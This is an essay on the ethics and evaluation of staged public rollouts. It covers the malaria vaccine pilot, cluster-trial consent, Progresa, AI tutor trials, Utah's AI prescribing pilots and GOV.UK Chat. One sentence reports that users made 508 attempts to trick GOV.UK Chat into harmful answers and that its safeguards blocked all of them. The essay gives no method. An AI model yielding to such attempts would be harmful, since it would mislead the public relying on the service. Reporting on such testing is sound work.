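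The trial also left three safety questions open. Its two vaccine groups and one control group were all the same size. *Safety profile of the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine in infants and children* reports that, among children who started at 5 to 17 months, there were 21 cases of meningitis in the two vaccine groups and one in the control group. Cerebral malaria, which affects the brain, occurred 43 times in the vaccine groups and 10 times in the control group. Girls who received the vaccine also died at about twice the rate of girls who did not (67 of 2,967 against 17 of 1,503), according to Doshi (2020) in *WHO's malaria vaccine study represents a "serious breach of international ethical standards"*. The analysis of girls' deaths was not planned in advance, and European regulators thought the difference was probably due to chance.

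WHO therefore recommended a pilot before wider use, and Ghana, Kenya and Malawi began vaccinating in 2019. *Feasibility, safety, and impact of the RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine* (Asante, Mathanga and colleagues, 2024) describes the pilot's cluster randomisation, which means assigning whole towns, schools or clinics by lot instead of individuals. The health ministries divided the pilot regions into 158 areas of about 100,000 people each. In each country, a community representative drew one allocation at random from a list of balanced options. Half the areas got the vaccine immediately and the other half had to wait.

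The comparison areas were necessary because the suspected harms could appear long after a dose. In the earlier trial, cases of meningitis had occurred throughout the four years of follow-up. Schellenberg, Hamel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing safety in the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine implementation programme* that a doctor who saw a case months after a dose would have had no reason to blame the vaccine. An independent board reviewed the safety data every six months.

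The ministries gave the vaccine at ordinary childhood clinics and relied on implied consent, as they did for other vaccines. Officials told communities the vaccine was coming, then treated a child's presence at the clinic as agreement. Parents could decline, but nobody asked them for written consent.

### The dispute over implied consent

The bioethicist Charles Weijer told Doshi that "implied consent is no consent at all", because nobody could be sure that parents had received the information or understood it. According to WHO, communities heard that this was a "pilot introduction", but Doshi reports that parents did not hear that their children were in a study. WHO's training material for the three countries mentioned the meningitis and cerebral malaria cases but not the deaths among girls. WHO considered the evidence about those deaths too weak to count as even a potential risk. But the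 evaluators had made the difference in deaths between girls and boys one of their main outcomes, so it's hard to see why parents weren't told about it.

WHO replied that this was the introduction of a vaccine through routine services, not research. It said that this was "not an experimental vaccine", that regulators had found its benefits outweighed its risks, and that parents could opt out (Muchangi, 2020, *WHO denies breaching ethics in Kenya malaria vaccine pilot*). It also said that a lottery was a fair way to share limited doses (Borfitz, 2020, *WHO Malaria Vaccine 'Rollout' In Africa Raises Ethical Questions*). Four ethics boards had approved the evaluation plans, and the evaluators asked for consent before collecting data beyond routine care. So parents might be asked to consent to data collection, but not to taking part in a test of the vaccine.

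Jonathan Kimmelman, another bioethicist, answered in Borfitz's article that researchers often run trials of approved treatments and still obtain consent. He also suspected that the organisers had planned the rollout partly to get better data. Asante and colleagues' later account supports that suspicion. In two of the countries, the lottery balanced the areas on past hospital admissions, which helps to measure the vaccine's effects but isn't needed to share doses fairly.

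In *Integrating public health programs and research after the malaria vaccine implementation program*, Van der Graaf, Macklin and colleagues concluded that the malaria vaccine pilot did not meet the CIOMS guidelines' requirements for consent or independent ethics review. They wanted WHO to publish the full protocol. They also wanted parents whose children were already enrolled to be told about the open questions and given a real chance to refuse.

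In *Is "Implied Consent" Ethically Permissible in WHO's Malaria Vaccine Pilot Introduction?*, Brown (2020) argues that the pilot did not meet the minimal-risk requirement for a board to waive consent. Brown wrongly treats the three safety signals as established dangers. Still, organisers can hardly call the risk minimal when they are studying whether the vaccine increases deaths among girls.

Full research consent for the 720,000 children whom WHO expected to vaccinate would have been a huge task. *Taking social relationships seriously* describes an earlier malaria vaccine trial on the Kenyan coast that used a consent process with several steps, each responding to questions raised in the previous one, but that trial had only 400 children. Using existing conversations would have been easier. WHO says that health workers already spoke to parents individually about the vaccine. They could have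 added that a lottery had chosen the district, that researchers were checking for meningitis and for deaths among girls, and that a child whose parents refused would still get every other vaccine. Kimmelman concedes that it is difficult to mention a weak suspicion without making it sound likely. That is a good reason to test the wording on parents first, but not to leave out the suspicion.

### What the pilot found

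Refusals would probably not have ruined the study. Asante and colleagues compared all children of eligible age in the vaccine areas with those in the comparison areas, whether or not they received a dose. Refusals would therefore have made any effect look smaller, without turning the comparison into one between willing and unwilling families.

The researchers also used children of ineligible ages to correct for differences between the areas. Among children old enough for at least one dose, there were 2,386 deaths in the vaccine areas and 2,362 in the comparison areas, not counting injuries. That looks like no benefit at all. But among children who were too young or too old for the vaccine, the areas recorded 4,419 and 4,031 deaths, so the vaccine areas had more recorded deaths anyway. The corrected ratio is

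$$\frac{2386/4419}{2362/4031}\approx 0.92.$$

Calculating this for each country and then combining the results gives 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.84 to 1.02.

After two years, the researchers found no evidence of the three suspected harms.

| Question | Ratio, vaccine areas to comparison areas | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions with meningitis | 0.63 | 0.22 to 1.79 |
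| Hospital admissions with cerebral malaria | 1.03 | 0.61 to 1.74 |
| Effect on girls' deaths relative to boys' | 1.03 | 0.88 to 1.21 |
| Hospital admissions with severe malaria, children eligible for three doses | 0.68 | 0.49 to 0.95 |
| Deaths except from injury, children eligible for three doses | 0.91 | 0.82 to 1.00 |

The meningitis result is reassuring even though many eligible children had not had the vaccine. If the vaccine had multiplied the risk by ten and only half the eligible children had received it, the rate among all of them would still have been 5.5 times normal. The cerebral malaria result is less certain, and the researchers could not rule out an increase as large as the earlier trial suggested.

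WHO recommended wider use of the malaria vaccine in October 2021. *Status of Malaria Vaccine Introduction* reports that the vaccine's introduction reduced deaths by 13% over the whole evaluation. Ghana extended vaccination to its comparison areas in 2023, according to *POST introduction evaluation (PIE) of the malaria vaccine*. So, in hindsight, the children with the most reason to complain were those in areas that had to wait, where parents had no chance to accept or refuse the vaccine.

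These results do not justify the way the ministries obtained consent, because nobody had them in 2019. If the vaccine had turned out to double deaths among girls, parents would have learned that officials had suspected this but had not told them. Christine Stabell Benn, a vaccine researcher, warned in Doshi's article that this could be a disaster for public trust in vaccines.

Implied consent also made it impossible to count refusals. In March 2020, Kenya's health ministry put uptake at 100%, Muchangi reports. A later household survey found that 79% of one-year-olds in Kenya's vaccine areas had received a first dose. The vaccine's coverage was lower than the measles vaccine's, which Asante and colleagues attribute to missed opportunities, but some parents of unvaccinated children may have refused. A ministry that treats opening an app as consent would likewise be unable to tell people who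 had refused the assistant from people who had never heard of it.

### The Ottawa Statement and gatekeeper permission

Individual consent can still be possible in a cluster trial. In the malaria pilot, a lottery chose the districts, but nurses vaccinated one child at a time. *Ottawa statement on the ethical design and conduct of cluster randomized trials* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) is the main guidance on such trials. Weijer, its lead author, was applying guidance he had helped write when he criticised WHO.

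The statement first asks researchers to identify their participants. People are participants if they are meant to receive the intervention or the comparison condition, or if researchers directly manipulate their surroundings. They are also participants if researchers interact with them to collect data about them, or obtain identifiable private information about them for the study. Anyone outside these groups is not a participant, even if the trial affects them.

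Suppose a city tests an assistant in half its housing offices. Tenants who receive the assistant are participants, and so are caseworkers if the trial changes how they work. A tenant who only uses the counter is also a participant if researchers read her file with her name on it. But if her repair takes three weeks longer because the assistant has flooded the office with requests, and no researcher looks at her case, she probably isn't a participant. The statement's consent rules then don't protect her, even though the trial may harm her more than anyone else.

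As under the CIOMS guidelines, researchers need each participant's consent unless an ethics committee waives it for a minimal-risk trial that would otherwise be infeasible. Researchers can hold the lottery before seeking consent, but they must then ask people as soon as they identify them, and before intervening or collecting their data. The malaria pilot could have followed this rule by asking each parent at the clinic, and a city can follow it by asking each user on the assistant's first screen.

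Gatekeeper permission comes from a person or body responsible for a group, such as a school head or council. Researchers should obtain it if a trial may substantially affect the group's interests and the gatekeeper has legitimate authority over those interests. It does not replace members' consent. A mayor could let the ministry put the assistant in the town's housing office, require extra counter staff, or refuse to have the trial there. But she could not consent on tenants' behalf to researchers reading their conversations, and a school head could not consent on pupils' behalf to a company training its model on their homework questions.

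Staff need the same protection from pressure as benefit claimants do, and the statement tells ethics committees to watch for such pressure. The director of the housing office can permit the trial, but should neither ask the caseworkers to join nor see who declined.

In the village of Dielmo in Senegal, where malaria research has continued since 1990, researchers get permission from both the village and each participant. They explain the project to the assembled villagers, who approve it and renew their approval every year. They also obtain written consent from each participant, or from the guardian of a child under 15, with the school director as an independent witness, according to *Risk Factors for Plasmodium falciparum Gametocyte Positivity in a Longitudinal Cohort*. The village can end the research by declining to renew its approval, and a family can stay out while the research continues.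 A town of 100,000 can't assemble, but its council could vote every year on whether the assistant stays in public offices.

Choko, Roshandel and colleagues note that the Ottawa Statement does not explicitly focus on low- and middle-income countries, where cluster trials are common. For a national programme, the bigger gap concerns the tenant with the delayed repair. The statement recommends consulting the group when a trial may substantially affect its interests, and gatekeepers can demand safeguards, but neither consultation nor safeguards give her a right to refuse.

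### The Florida Keys mosquito votes

The British company Oxitec wanted to release genetically modified male mosquitoes in Key Haven, a small community near Key West in Florida. The males would mate with wild females and pass on a gene that kills the offspring, shrinking the population of a species that can carry Zika. Households could not opt out individually, the way a parent can decline a vaccine for a child, because they had no way to keep the mosquitoes out of their gardens.

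The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the trial in August 2016. Because many residents objected, the local mosquito control district put the trial to a vote in Key Haven and in Monroe County, which contains Key Haven, according to the O'Neill Institute's *Genetically modified mosquitoes the key to eliminating Zika*. In November, 65% of Key Haven voters opposed the trial, while 58% of Monroe County voters supported it.

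Neither vote was binding. The district's elected board would decide, and three of its five seats were on the ballot that day, the radio station WLRN (2016) reported. The board then approved a contract with Oxitec by three votes to two, according to Gov1's *Florida Voters Move GMO Mosquitoes Trial, Zika Solve Forward*.

The board's chairman, Phil Goodman, told KFF Health News that Key Haven's voters had received bad information about the trial's safety. He expected the board to go ahead at another site in the county. *Genetically modified mosquitoes could be released in Florida Keys by spring* (Glenza, 2016) reports that Oxitec dropped Key Haven and needed new federal approval to release its mosquitoes elsewhere. The move was a scientific setback, because the company had considered Key Haven ideal. Seawater and the island's main highway isolated the mosquitoes there, which would have made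 the results easier to interpret.

Dropping Key Haven was a reasonable way to respect both results, but people at the next site had voted only as part of the county, so nobody knew whether most of them would accept the trial next to their homes. A trial may have nowhere to go if every neighbourhood has a veto, but without vetoes the county can place the risk wherever the fewest voters live.

Key Haven's voters had to say whether they favoured an "effectiveness trial" with genetically modified mosquitoes, according to ContagionLive's *Election Results Show Split on Using GMO-mosquitoes in Florida*. A yes vote would not have shown how long they would accept the trial, what result should end it, or whether they would accept a different mosquito later. These omissions matter even more with an AI assistant, because the supplier may replace the model several times before the next election.

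A government should therefore announce before a vote which voters will decide which questions. National voters could decide whether to have the programme at all, and each town's voters could decide whether to host an early stage. A town's veto is reasonable while other towns are willing and most of the risk is local. It makes less sense if the assistant sends appeals to a single national office, because residents of a town that refuses will still wait in the longer queue.

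### Consent afterwards in South Korea's trauma rooms

Sometimes people can be asked for consent only after their data has been collected. On 6 May 2026, South Korea's science ministry allowed a test of an AI system for patients with severe injuries under its regulatory sandbox, which suspends particular rules for a limited time and on set conditions. The developers may record video in trauma rooms without asking first, because many patients there are unconscious, but they must seek consent afterwards and remove identifying details, according to a patent attorney's column, *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야* (권, 2026).

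Patients asked for consent afterwards can't undo the recording, but they can decide what happens to the video. To protect that choice, the hospital should keep the video away from developers until the patient has answered, and delete it if the patient refuses or never replies. Unlike emergency treatment, training a model can usually wait until an unconscious patient wakes up. The hospital also needs a rule for patients who die or never recover enough to decide, and for relatives and staff who appear in the video.

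권 compares this case with two other sandbox projects. In one, developers of delivery robots may use original street video. In the other, a service that detects phone scams may compare a caller's voice with features of known criminals' voices. 권 points out that the patients, pedestrians and callers never applied to join a sandbox. The companies remain liable for damage, and the authorities can stop a test that endangers people. 권 adds that limits on access, sharing and storage need as much testing as the technology.

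An assistant will collect data about non-users in the same way. A woman may paste her brother's medical letter into it to ask what a word means, or let it phone a plumber who doesn't realise he is talking to software. She can't consent for either man. The assistant should use the letter only to answer her question, and identify itself as software at the start of the call. The scam detector is a useful model because it compares voices on the phone itself.

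In August 2026, South Korea's parliament also passed a more general rule that will let developers use lawfully collected personal data to build AI when data without names would not be enough and there is a public need. Developers will have to take stronger precautions and get approval from the country's privacy commission. The rule takes effect six months after promulgation. It may reduce the need for special sandbox permits, but it also shifts more of these decisions from the people whose data is used to the commission.

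### Four ways for a public to say yes

The public can give permission through legislation, a referendum, a citizens' panel or a consultation. A citizens' panel is a group of residents, usually chosen by lottery, who hear evidence and make recommendations. The four methods differ most in the effect of a refusal.

| Method | Who is bound | Who can refuse | How the public withdraws permission |
|---|---|---|---|
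| Legislation | Everyone the law covers, including the ministry and the supplier | A majority of legislators, and individuals only where the law lets them opt out | Legislators repeal the law or let it expire |
| Referendum | The government if the result is binding, and nobody if it is advisory | A majority of voters, and a single town only if its result counts separately | Another vote, if someone has the power to call one |
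| Citizens' panel | Nobody, unless the government has promised to follow its advice | Panel members can advise against the plan, but other residents have no vote | The panel meets again and changes its advice |
| Consultation | Nobody, although officials may have to consider the responses | Nobody, since respondents can only object | There is no permission to withdraw, so people can only object again |

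Of the four options, only legislation can reliably create rights for non-users, such as compensation or guaranteed in-person service. Its weakness, as van de Poel concedes, is that a majority can sacrifice a minority. A referendum has the same weakness and also reduces a complicated plan to one question.

A citizens' panel can look at the details, and organisers can make sure it includes people who do not use chatbots. If its 50 members are chosen purely at random, there is about a 36% chance that a group making up 2% of the population will have no one on the panel ($0.98^{50}\approx 0.36$). If that group is blind residents or speakers of a small language, the organisers should reserve places for them. The panel still can't consent for anyone else, so a ministry should not present the panel's approval as the public's agreement.

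A consultation is best at finding problems that officials have missed, but it measures support poorly, as the many template emails about Free Basics showed. The ministry should publish which objections changed the plan and why it rejected the others.

An end date matters for local permission as well as for permission granted by a legislature. If permission lasts until somebody objects successfully, people harmed by the programme have to campaign against it while the ministry carries on. Under a rule like Dielmo's, the programme's organisers have to win approval again each year. A council that declines should be able to remove the assistant from its own offices without losing money for other services.

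### Protecting people who never use the assistant

Collective permission can justify a programme, but it doesn't help someone the programme harms, such as a woman whose appeal now takes three months longer. Before launch, the organisers should list who could be affected without using the assistant. For a benefits assistant, that includes other claimants, caseworkers, relatives whose details users type in, and landlords who receive letters it wrote. The organisers should speak to people in each group, because a ministry is unlikely to guess everything that could go wrong for them.

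They should then measure what happens to these people in towns with and without the assistant. The malaria evaluators recorded child deaths throughout the pilot areas, including among children who were never eligible for the vaccine. Similarly, a ministry could track how long handwritten appeals take and how often they succeed, which usage logs and satisfaction surveys inside the app would not record. If the appeals office is national, however, any delay also affects towns without the assistant, so the ministry also has to compare waiting times with those before the launch.

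Non-users also need a way to complain without creating an account, and compensation if the programme costs them money. If someone's rent support arrives late because of the backlog, they shouldn't have to prove which of the extra appeals an assistant wrote. The ministry could pay everyone whose case exceeds a published time limit, whatever caused the delay.

If one caseworker decides 25 appeals a month, the office needs 20 more caseworkers to handle the 500 extra appeals, and the ministry should have the budget for them before the assistant starts writing appeals. The ministry should not respond by making it difficult to appeal again, because many of the extra appeals may come from people who were always entitled to the money but had never managed to write the letter.

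## Choosing who gets the assistant first and how fast it spreads

Hiring 20 caseworkers takes months, so a careful ministry would launch the assistant gradually even if it could launch everywhere at once. This also lets the ministry compare towns that have the assistant with towns still waiting for it. If claims speed up equally in both, something other than the assistant probably caused the improvement.

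The comparison can mislead if the ministry chooses the first towns badly. If it starts with towns whose mayors volunteer, it will probably get well-run offices that were going to improve anyway. If it starts with the worst offices, some of them may improve simply because the previous year was unusually bad. A lottery avoids both problems, and Mexico used one for a national programme in the 1990s.

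### Mexico's Progresa

In August 1997, Mexico's government introduced Progresa, which paid cash to poor rural mothers if their children attended school regularly and the family went for health checks. The programme expanded in phases. By early 2000 it had reached nearly 2.6 million families in 72,345 localities, according to *The application of social cost-benefit analysis to the evaluation of PROGRESA*.

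For the evaluation, the government used 506 poor localities in seven states. The 320 localities picked by lottery got the programme first, in 1998, and the other 186 had to wait. The Center for Global Development says the wait was two years, though other accounts say about 18 months. Researchers from the International Food Policy Research Institute surveyed some 24,000 households in both groups about every six months.

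Progresa affected schooling most at secondary level, where about 67% of girls and 73% of boys had been enrolled before the programme. It raised enrolment by 7.2 to 9.3 percentage points for girls and 3.5 to 5.8 points for boys. Young children were also ill less often. A good harvest or a new school can also raise enrolment, but these were about as likely in the 186 localities as in the 320, so the researchers could attribute the difference to Progresa.

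Even with 506 localities, Progresa's evaluation sample was too small to measure the programme's effect on infant deaths, which are rare. *Providing a Healthier Start to Life* (Barham, 2006) instead used the programme's gradual spread across the country and found that infant deaths in rural areas fell. This evidence is weaker than a lottery would provide, because the government had reasons for reaching some places earlier. The study was possible only because the government had expanded the programme in phases and kept records of them.

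### When a lottery is fair

If a government can't serve everyone at once, a lottery gives people with equal claims an equal chance of going first, and nobody can get ahead by knowing an official. A lottery makes less sense when claims differ a lot. Progresa's organisers dealt with this by selecting poor localities first and drawing lots only among those that qualified.

However, the 186 localities waited mainly so that researchers would have a comparison. Scarcity does not fully explain the wait, because the programme was enrolling tens of thousands of other localities in the meantime and could surely have included 186 more. Making people wait for a comparison can be justified if the wait is short and the results help decide whether millions of families keep getting the money, but this is a different justification from a shortage of funds.

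A ministry launching an AI assistant will find it even harder to justify a staged rollout by citing scarcity, because software doesn't run out as vaccine doses do. The limits are more likely to be counter staff, people who can check answers in each language, and money to pay the supplier. The ministry should say which of these applies. If none does, it should admit that it is making some towns wait to find out whether the assistant is safe and useful.

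Nearly every family in Progresa would have preferred the money sooner, but the first users of an assistant get any faults that testers missed along with its benefits. A lottery shares out both, but it should decide only which towns are offered the assistant, since each resident can still refuse it. Towns need to give gatekeeper permission before they enter the lottery.

Van de Poel's conditions require extra protection for vulnerable people. Including them early, with a human adviser who checks the assistant's answers, would be better than leaving them out of the early stages. Leaving them out is the simplest protection, but the ministry would then learn nothing about how the assistant works for blind or very old residents until everyone had it.

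### What comparison groups revealed about AI tutors

Pupils usually get better at maths over a school year whether or not they have an AI tutor. A school that tests them before and after could credit the tutor with progress they would have made anyway, or miss that it held them back. For example, if an average pupil would gain 10 marks over the year without a tutor but gains only 6 with one, the school would see an improvement of 6 marks even though the tutor did harm. Several trials reported in 2026 used comparison groups to avoid this mistake, and their results differed considerably.

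*Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team, Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial with 1,763 pupils at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. In 24 of 48 classrooms, teachers used the Guided Learning feature of Google's Gemini in half of each week's maths lessons for eight weeks. The other classes continued as usual. On a test without AI, pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The main analysis covers only 1,423 pupils, according to the AEA RCT Registry, a register of economics trials. The comparison also can't separate the effect of Gemini from the effect of working on computers in a new kind of lesson.

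In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed low-performing pupils at 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Pupils chosen by lottery used lessons from Khan Academy, an education website, and its AI tutor, Khanmigo. They gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, which the abstract notes is about the same as Khan Academy produces without the tutor. Most pupils hardly used Khanmigo as a tutor. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news outlet, that it works for a keen student but "most students don't use it that way".

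How teachers and students use the tool may explain much of the difference. In Sierra Leone, teachers built it into lessons, while pupils in Tennessee had to open the tutor themselves. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors designed the AI for their own courses, and learning improved. The review *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial with 95 undergraduates in which structured use of an AI assistant raised scores by 0.86 standard deviations and unstructured use by only 0.09. But guidance doesn't always help. In another trial in the same review, neither kind of access made a clear difference, and students with AI attempted fewer practice questions.

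A ministry should therefore be wary of relying on somebody else's result. It also can't rely on usage figures alone, however detailed. J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026), a guide from a research centre that runs randomised trials, warns that data on engagement and technical performance cannot show by themselves whether people's lives improve.

#### When the comparison group uses AI too

People waiting for the ministry's assistant can already use a commercial one. Suppose 80% of claimants in the first towns use the ministry's assistant, 40% in the waiting towns use a commercial chatbot, and both tools are equally good. The measured effect will then be half what it would have been if nobody in the waiting towns had used AI. This smaller figure is the right one for deciding whether the programme is worth its cost, because it measures what the programme adds, but it understates how much assistants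 affect the people who use them.

The technology also changes during the trial. The Center for Global Development's *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026) calculates that planned AI trials last 11.3 months on average, long enough for more than three generations of models. Its suggestions include adding a third group that gets a version of the tool that is cheaper or runs on most phones. This seems especially useful for a national programme, because a ministry may pilot the supplier's best model and then be able to afford only a smaller one for everybody.

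### Phase-in and stepped-wedge designs

Progresa's evaluation used a phase-in design, in which everyone eventually receives the programme and a lottery decides who receives it first. A stepped-wedge design does this in several steps. The organisers divide towns into groups, draw lots for the order, and switch one group to the programme at each step while measuring every group throughout. From 1986, for example, vaccination teams in The Gambia took up a hepatitis B vaccine one after another, in random order, over about four years. A schedule for an assistant might look like this.

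| Towns | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Present service | Assistant | Assistant | Assistant |
| Group B | Present service | Present service | Assistant | Assistant |
| Group C | Present service | Present service | Present service | Assistant |

A stepped wedge suits a ministry that can train only a third of its offices at a time, and it is easier to defend politically than making half the country wait a year. But more towns have the assistant in the later months, so anything else that changes over the year can look like its effect. If heating claims slow down every office in winter, the assistant would look responsible in a simple before-and-after comparison. Researchers therefore have to compare towns within the same quarter.

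An AI supplier may change its product partway through a rollout, which a vaccine manufacturer usually doesn't do. If the supplier replaces the model in July, Group A starts with the old model and Group B with the new one. If Group B does better, the cause might be the new model or what the staff learned from Group A's mistakes. The ministry could keep a few randomly chosen towns on the old version for a while, unless the new one fixes a safety fault. At the very least, it should record which version each user had on each day.

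The design can also compare at most six months of use with none, because Group C gets the assistant in October and no untreated towns remain. Progresa had the same problem. Researchers looking for later effects on children's growth found none when they compared the original two groups, apparently because the children who had waited caught up. They did find effects when they used a new set of localities that had never had the programme. Over-reliance on an assistant may take longer than six months to show, so some towns might need to wait longer. Alternatively, the ministry could recruit a comparison group from people who choose never to use the assistant, though they may be unusual in other ways.

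### Spillover between users and non-users

A comparison is also misleading if the programme affects the comparison group, which researchers call spillover. The economists Manuela Angelucci and Giacomo De Giorgi later found that in villages with Progresa, families too well off to qualify also consumed more, partly because they received more gifts and loans. If the evaluators had drawn lots among families within each village, the comparison families would have gained too, and the programme's effect would have looked smaller than it was.

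Spillover can also hide harm completely. In the earlier example of the appeals office, the backlog makes everyone in town wait three months longer. If researchers compare users with non-users in the same town, both groups wait equally long, so the assistant appears to cause no delay. Comparing towns reveals the delay if each town has its own appeals office. If five towns share one office, the lottery should assign all five together.

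The Sierra Leone trial was exposed to this problem on a smaller scale. The trial plan, Fab AI's *Evaluating the impact of Gemini Guided Learning on mathematics achievement*, assigned classrooms within the same school and grade to different groups. This makes the two groups very similar, but a pupil could explain what she had learned to a friend in the next classroom, or a teacher could borrow a colleague's lesson. Either would probably make the measured effect too small.

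Organisers can measure spillover by varying the share of people in each town who are offered the assistant. In France, Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and other economists did this with a service that helped young graduates find work. They randomly set the share of job seekers who would be offered help in each of 235 areas, from none to all, then randomly chose who got it. Those who got help were more likely to find a stable job, but partly at the expense of job seekers in the same area who didn't. An ordinary trial would have exaggerated the benefit by using those displaced job seekers as the baseline.

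A ministry could offer its assistant to none, 25%, 50% or 75% of claimants in different towns. If claimants without the assistant wait longer in the 75% towns than in the 25% towns, the ministry has found a harm that would get worse in a national launch. The ministry can't stop these claimants from using a commercial chatbot, but it can control who gets the assistant connected to its benefits system.

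### Why whole towns need larger trials

Assigning towns reduces spillover, but it makes each participant less informative. People in one town share an office, a manager and a local economy, so the tenth person there adds less new information than the first. The standard correction is the design effect,

$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of people measured in each cluster (a town or classroom, for example) and $\rho$ measures how alike people in the same cluster are, from 0 for no more alike than strangers to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of participants by the design effect gives the number of independent people they are worth.

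The Sierra Leone trial had about 37 pupils per classroom. If $\rho$ were 0.15 (an illustrative value, not the trial's own), the design effect would be $1+36\times0.15=6.4$, and the 1,763 pupils would provide about as much information as 275 independent ones. Adjusting for earlier test scores can recover much of the lost precision. Still, a trial with 48 classrooms is fairly small, and describing it by its 1,763 pupils makes it sound larger.

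In the earlier calculation for individual consent, a trial needed 43,000 people per group to detect a rise in serious mistakes from 1.0% to 1.2%. Suppose the ministry assigns whole towns instead of individuals, checks 1,000 claims in each, and finds that $\rho$ is only 0.01. The design effect is about 11, so each group needs about 473,000 claims from 473 towns. Checking more claims per town barely helps, because each town gives at most as much information as $1/\rho=100$ independent people. Even if the ministry checked every claim, the trial would need at least 430 towns per group.

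Few countries have 860 suitable towns. With a $\rho$ of 0.001, 86 towns per group would be enough, so the ministry should estimate $\rho$ from old claims records before choosing a design. It could also assign people individually for questions with little spillover, such as which version gives more accurate answers, and assign whole towns only for questions about queues.

### Software's canary release

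Software companies use canary releases to introduce new versions gradually. Engineers send a new version to a small share of users and watch for crashes, slow responses and other faults before releasing it more widely. The name comes from the canaries that miners carried to warn them of poisonous gas.

In *Experimenting with AI-driven Systems* (2025), Meta engineers Lees and Martin Montull describe how the company rolls out new models in its advertising systems, where thousands of experiments run at once. A new model first has to pass automatic offline tests. It then runs as a canary in an isolated environment before engineers extend it region by region, with health checks during the expansion. They also have a "Big Red Button" for emergencies.

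Canary releases are very good at catching faults that show up quickly in the logs. If an update stops the assistant from opening the clinic's booking page, a canary on 1% of traffic could reveal the fault within minutes, and 99% of users would never notice. A ministry should require a canary release for every model update, however many stages the programme has already passed.

But a canary release can miss an error that only shows up outside the system. Suppose an update in March makes the assistant give a user the wrong deadline for a disability claim. In May the user files too late, and in July the ministry rejects the claim. The canary would have ended in the first week of March with every indicator normal, and perhaps with slightly higher user ratings because the answers sounded more confident.

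### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah provides an example of stages with gates. The state can relax particular rules for a company testing AI, initially for up to 12 months. One agreement lets Nolla Health's system prescribe only approved topical treatments, such as creams, to adults whose acne isn't severe.

According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, a doctor reviews a sample each week. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

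The state's own account is stricter. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that two independent doctors must approve each prescription in the first stage. To move to weekly review, the system must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases, and must never have missed a "hard stop", such as a pregnant patient who should not get the drug. The last stage requires monthly checks of at least 10% of prescriptions. The two accounts need reconciling, because a rule that moves on after 100 patients, with no pass mark, doesn't test the AI's performance.

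The pass marks are useful but leave a lot unknown. If the AI missed no hard stops among 100 patients, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, and if it missed none among 600, the rate could be as high as 0.5%. Agreement also depends on how carefully the doctors look. Doctors who see the AI's recommendation first may tend to accept it, so some should decide before seeing it. Above all, the gates don't compare these patients with similar people who went to a clinic, so they can't show whether anyone's skin improved more or less than it would have otherwise.

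An earlier pilot in Utah shows that organisers can set the threshold for moving to the next phase too low. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. Originally, the pilot could move to its second phase after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of 1.3 per drug. The AI could have met that threshold mostly with blood-pressure pills and hardly been tested on psychiatric drugs. The Utah Office of AI Policy later changed the rule to require 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines. A benefits assistant likewise needs a separate minimum for each type of benefit and each language.

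On 20 April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board sent a letter urging the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The state's reply the next day, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. After about three months, doctors were still approving every renewal, and nobody had reported a serious safety incident. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* also acknowledges that the office had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. Checking safety first is sensible, but the office has to record what happens to patients from the start, or it will have nothing to compare the later phases with.

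### GOV.UK Chat

The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) took much longer over GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions using the government's published guidance. According to UKAuthority's *GDS reports progress on GenAI chatbot for GOV.UK*, development began in 2023 and early experiments produced some wrong answers, so GDS kept testing.

The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people used the chatbot on the web and asked 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people used a version inside the GOV.UK app for four weeks and asked 2,670 questions. Measured accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%. Assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards for published government content, and many of the failures were incomplete answers. People also made 508 attempts to trick the chatbot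 into a harmful or inappropriate response, and its safeguards blocked them all.

GDS then opened Chat to all users of the app on 26 March 2026 without advertising it. Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions in the following weeks, and that Chat performed as well as in the recent pilot. GDS officially launched Chat on 14 May. Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* reports that the app then had 563,000 registered users, who could choose whether to turn Chat on. In August, Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called it an experimental tool. GDS planned to start testing ways to offer it on the GOV.UK website later in 2026.

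The quiet release was a clever stage because it let the Government Digital Service (GDS) watch real users without a sudden rush. Its *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that software flags possible safety and quality problems for people to review. But at 90% accuracy, about 1,500 of those 15,000 answers would have fallen short of the standard. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many were only incomplete and how many gave someone the wrong deadline. GDS reported the 90% without naming a pass mark, so outsiders can't tell what score would have delayed the launch.

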